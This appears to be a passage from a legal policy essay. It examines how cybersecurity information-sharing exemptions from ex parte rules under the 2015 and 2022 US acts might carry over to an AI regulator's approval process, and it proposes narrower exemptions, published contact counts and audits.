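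The 2015 act was in force on 5 December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. It first lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress renewed it retroactively the following February, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. A temporary funding measure then extended it to the December date, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to extend the act's liability protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). A developer deciding whether to report sensitive information would have good reason to want more durable legal protection.

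The *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022* will require certain companies to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Section 681e(b)(4) of title 6 exempts these reports, and voluntary reports under the 2022 act, from ex parte rules in almost the same words as the 2015 act. The clause is law, but mandatory reporting had not begun by November 2026. The government missed an October 2025 deadline for the rule that will start it. Mascellino reported that the final version had gone to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still under review on 10 November.

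Congress also limited how officials can use information from these exempt channels. Governments generally may not use indicators shared under the 2015 act to regulate a company's lawful activities, although the indicators may inform cybersecurity rules. Under section 681e(c)(3), nobody may use a report submitted under the 2022 act as evidence in a court or before a regulator. These limits make the exemptions easier to accept, because a company gains less by putting its arguments into a security report that officials can't use to decide its case.

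The same limits would be awkward for an AI regulator. If Alder reported through such a channel that its safeguards had failed, the director might be unable to cite the report as a reason to refuse approval. The testers would have to find the flaw themselves. The 2002 act expressly lets agencies use information they obtain independently, and any exemption for AI developers should do the same. Otherwise a company could protect itself from a bad finding by reporting the problem first.

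A security exemption could also defeat the rule. The institutes spend much of their time on hacking, biological weapons and other threats, so a developer could describe almost any conversation with them as security information. A narrower exemption would cover reports of a danger but not arguments about what the government should do in response. Suppose one of Alder's engineers calls the director at midnight to say that someone has stolen a copy of the model. The director should answer and need not tell the laboratory first. But if the engineer goes on to argue that the theft is no reason to delay approval, she should put that part of the conversation on the record.

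The institute could also publish the number of contacts it had exempted every three months, with the reason for each. It could let an auditor read a sample of the notes, who could then see if developers had begun to label ordinary complaints as security reports.
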